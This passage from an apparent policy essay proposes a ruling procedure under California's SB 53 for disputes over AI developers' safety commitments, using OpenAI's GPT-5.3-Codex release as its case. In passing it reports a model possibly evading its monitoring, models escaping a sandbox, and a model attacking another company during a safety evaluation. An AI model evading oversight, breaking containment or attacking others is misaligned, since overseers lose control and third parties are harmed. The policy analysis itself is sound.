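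For future conduct, an amendment is usually better for the developer than a ruling. It takes effect quickly, and a court would also apply the new wording. But it can't excuse an earlier breach. If OpenAI's staff were already using the model on a large scale in January, an amendment in February would have left the company open to a penalty for the weeks before it.

OpenAI might also have found the justification uncomfortable to write. It would have had to explain why its staff could widely use the model without the safeguards the old text seemed to require, even though the model might be able to evade its monitoring. thezvi thought the stricter policy was the right one, and others would probably have said the same.

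SB 53 might not have required a justification for the amendment, because it requires one only for material changes. The new wording would have changed nothing if OpenAI was right about the original meaning, but would have removed an important safeguard if the critics were right. A careful company would publish its reasons in either case.

OpenAI explained its intended meaning in the system card and promised to make the framework clearer in future versions. This was weaker than an amendment because the old wording still applied on release day. A court might treat the explanation as some evidence of what OpenAI meant in 2025, but it isn't very convincing because it appeared on the day OpenAI benefited from it. Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated the plan before the release.

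A developer can use amendments to drop a promise once it becomes inconvenient, which is their weakness from the public's point of view. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. A ruling would hold a developer to what it had already published, so the public may have more reason to want rulings than developers do.

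If California wanted developers to ask for rulings, it could make amendments that weaken a commitment take effect only 30 days after they are published. Weakening a commitment would then take about as long as getting a ruling on it.

### A procedure for the next dispute

No government appears to have a ruling procedure designed for safety frameworks, so the proposal below borrows rules from other agencies where possible. Entries labelled "inference" are responses to the Codex dispute that nobody has tried for AI safety commitments.

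| Feature | Proposed rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A separate unit in the Attorney General's office, whose rulings bind the whole office under SB 53 | Inference, based loosely on the separation between IRS lawyers and examiners |
| Facts | An officer who knows the tests certifies all relevant results under penalty of perjury | IRS |
| Timing | Developers can ask about wording while a model is still in training | European Commission guidance on sufficiently advanced plans |
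| Deadline | 30 days after a complete request, and silence is not approval | British tax clearances for the deadline; inference for the effect of silence |
| Coverage | An answer about wording covers that sentence; an answer that relies on facts covers one version of a model | Inference |
| Lapse | The answer lapses if the sentence changes, or if the model or its use changes substantially | The CFPB's 2025 policy; inference for changes to the sentence |
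| Updates | The developer reports within 15 days if it learns that a certified fact is wrong | Inference |
| Publication | The question, answer and reasons are public, while technical details stay confidential | Inference, adapted from IRS deletions |
| Revocation | For the future only, unless a certified fact was wrong | IRS |

The legislature should give the new unit its binding power by statute, to avoid the doubts that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised about its General Counsel. A ruling should also stop the Attorney General from basing an unfair competition claim on the same supposed breach of SB 53. It shouldn't affect claims that the developer deceived people, or claims by anyone other than the Attorney General.

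Leaving interpretation to the developer wouldn't be enough. If it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a particular model, the company's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision under the framework. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group and can make decisions without it, so the state has little reason to defer to the group's interpretation, even if the arrangement works well inside the company.

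An authority could have answered the question about the two conditions before OpenAI finished testing, because the answer didn't depend on any test result. If OpenAI had asked on 5 January, an authority with a 30-day deadline would have had to answer by 4 February, the day before the release. A company that wanted protection for internal use before the release would have needed to ask sooner.

This works only if the developer notices the problem in time, and OpenAI wrote that it had noticed only "recently". OpenAI says it reviews its framework at least once a year. That review would be a natural time to look for unclear terms and send the authority a short list. Outsiders could also help find them, since the text is public.

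If the authority misses the deadline, the developer should be free to go ahead at its own risk, without the protection that companies got merely for asking under the European Commission's old notification system.

The rule on versions matters because companies replace models quickly, as Upstart's experience with its lending model showed. OpenAI released a faster variant, Codex-Spark, within days of GPT-5.3-Codex, and thezvi described it as apparently a distinct model with lower benchmark scores. An answer about the two conditions would have applied to both models, but one that relied on GPT-5.3-Codex's test results wouldn't have covered Spark automatically. In that case, OpenAI could have certified that Spark did no better on the same tests.

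The framework already contains a fairly good test for when a ruling should lapse. OpenAI must reassess a model if its deployment changes so much that the existing reports are no longer "reasonably applicable", or if an update makes it unexpectedly more capable by a large margin. An authority could use the same test, so the developer would have only one set of changes to watch for.

The authority also needs to learn when a fact it assumed was wrong, and the reports SB 53 already requires might not be enough. According to KQED, the law didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. An authority that relied on those reports might never learn that a model it had assumed to lack autonomy had attacked another company over a weekend.

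The revocation rule follows the IRS's. If the authority gave the favourable answer and later decided that the critics had been right, the developer would have to add the safeguards or restrict the model's use by a date the authority set, or immediately if the danger was serious. A developer that was honestly wrong about its own model would get no protection. This is harsh, but protecting honest mistakes would reward developers for running weak tests.

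### Objections to the procedure

If developers could get rulings, they might write vaguer commitments. The authority could respond by adopting the more protective reading whenever two readings are reasonable. Similarly, courts sometimes read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it. In the Codex dispute, the authority's rule would have led to an answer unfavourable to the developer, even if the official thought the arguments were evenly balanced.

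But a developer can also avoid strict readings by promising less. thezvi saw a related problem in SB 53, which in this case would punish OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. An advance ruling is less severe than a fine, but a strict rule would still make ambitious promises riskier than modest ones. The rule is probably still worth having, because a developer can avoid a strict reading by writing one clear sentence.

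Companies could capture the authority, because only a few would ask for rulings and the officials answering them might become sympathetic or hope to work for them. To reduce that risk, the authority could publish each question about wording and take comments for ten days, as the Federal Election Commission does. The Midas Project and Encode would have had a lot to say about the two conditions. The developer wouldn't have to reveal a secret launch, because the published question needn't name a model. An official could still favour a company, but public comments would make it harder to ignore the best argument against that company's reading.

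Outsiders might treat a ruling as an endorsement, as they apparently did with Upstart's letter. The authority should state at the start of each answer that it hasn't assessed the model's safety, and the law should bar developers from advertising the result. These measures would help only partly, because many people would understandably take "you do not need these safeguards" to mean "this model is safe without them".

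The state would struggle to hire people who understand frontier models well enough to make a ruling. Even developers' own tests are falling behind the models. In Transformer's *Going in blind*, Chris Painter of METR warned that "the water might boil before we can get the thermometer in". If OpenAI couldn't reliably measure long-range autonomy, a small state office couldn't either.

This is the main reason to limit most rulings to questions of wording. A lawyer with some technical help could have read OpenAI's tables and decided whether both conditions were necessary. But such a ruling leaves the developer to decide what the model can do, which is the more dangerous question.

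A request might describe weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The question about the two conditions needed very little such detail, because the framework was already public and OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring couldn't block harmful actions. OpenAI also published a summary of its internal report on cyber safeguards and withheld details that might help attackers, so a developer can evidently separate what is safe to publish from what isn't. For requests that need more detail, the legislature would have to exempt the confidential part from California's public records law.

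Developers might request too few rulings. thezvi wouldn't have delayed the release by even a day to avoid millions in fines, and the earlier estimate of what delay costs a developer suggests that most companies would agree. Asking early reduces this cost, but a developer may still prefer to keep an ambiguity that benefits it. California could therefore let outsiders ask about wording too, as New York lets anyone petition an agency for a declaratory ruling. The Midas Project could then have asked about the two conditions as soon as SB 53 took effect, without waiting for OpenAI to notice the problem. The authority would need the right to decline requests, or advocacy groups might send it every doubtful phrase in every framework.
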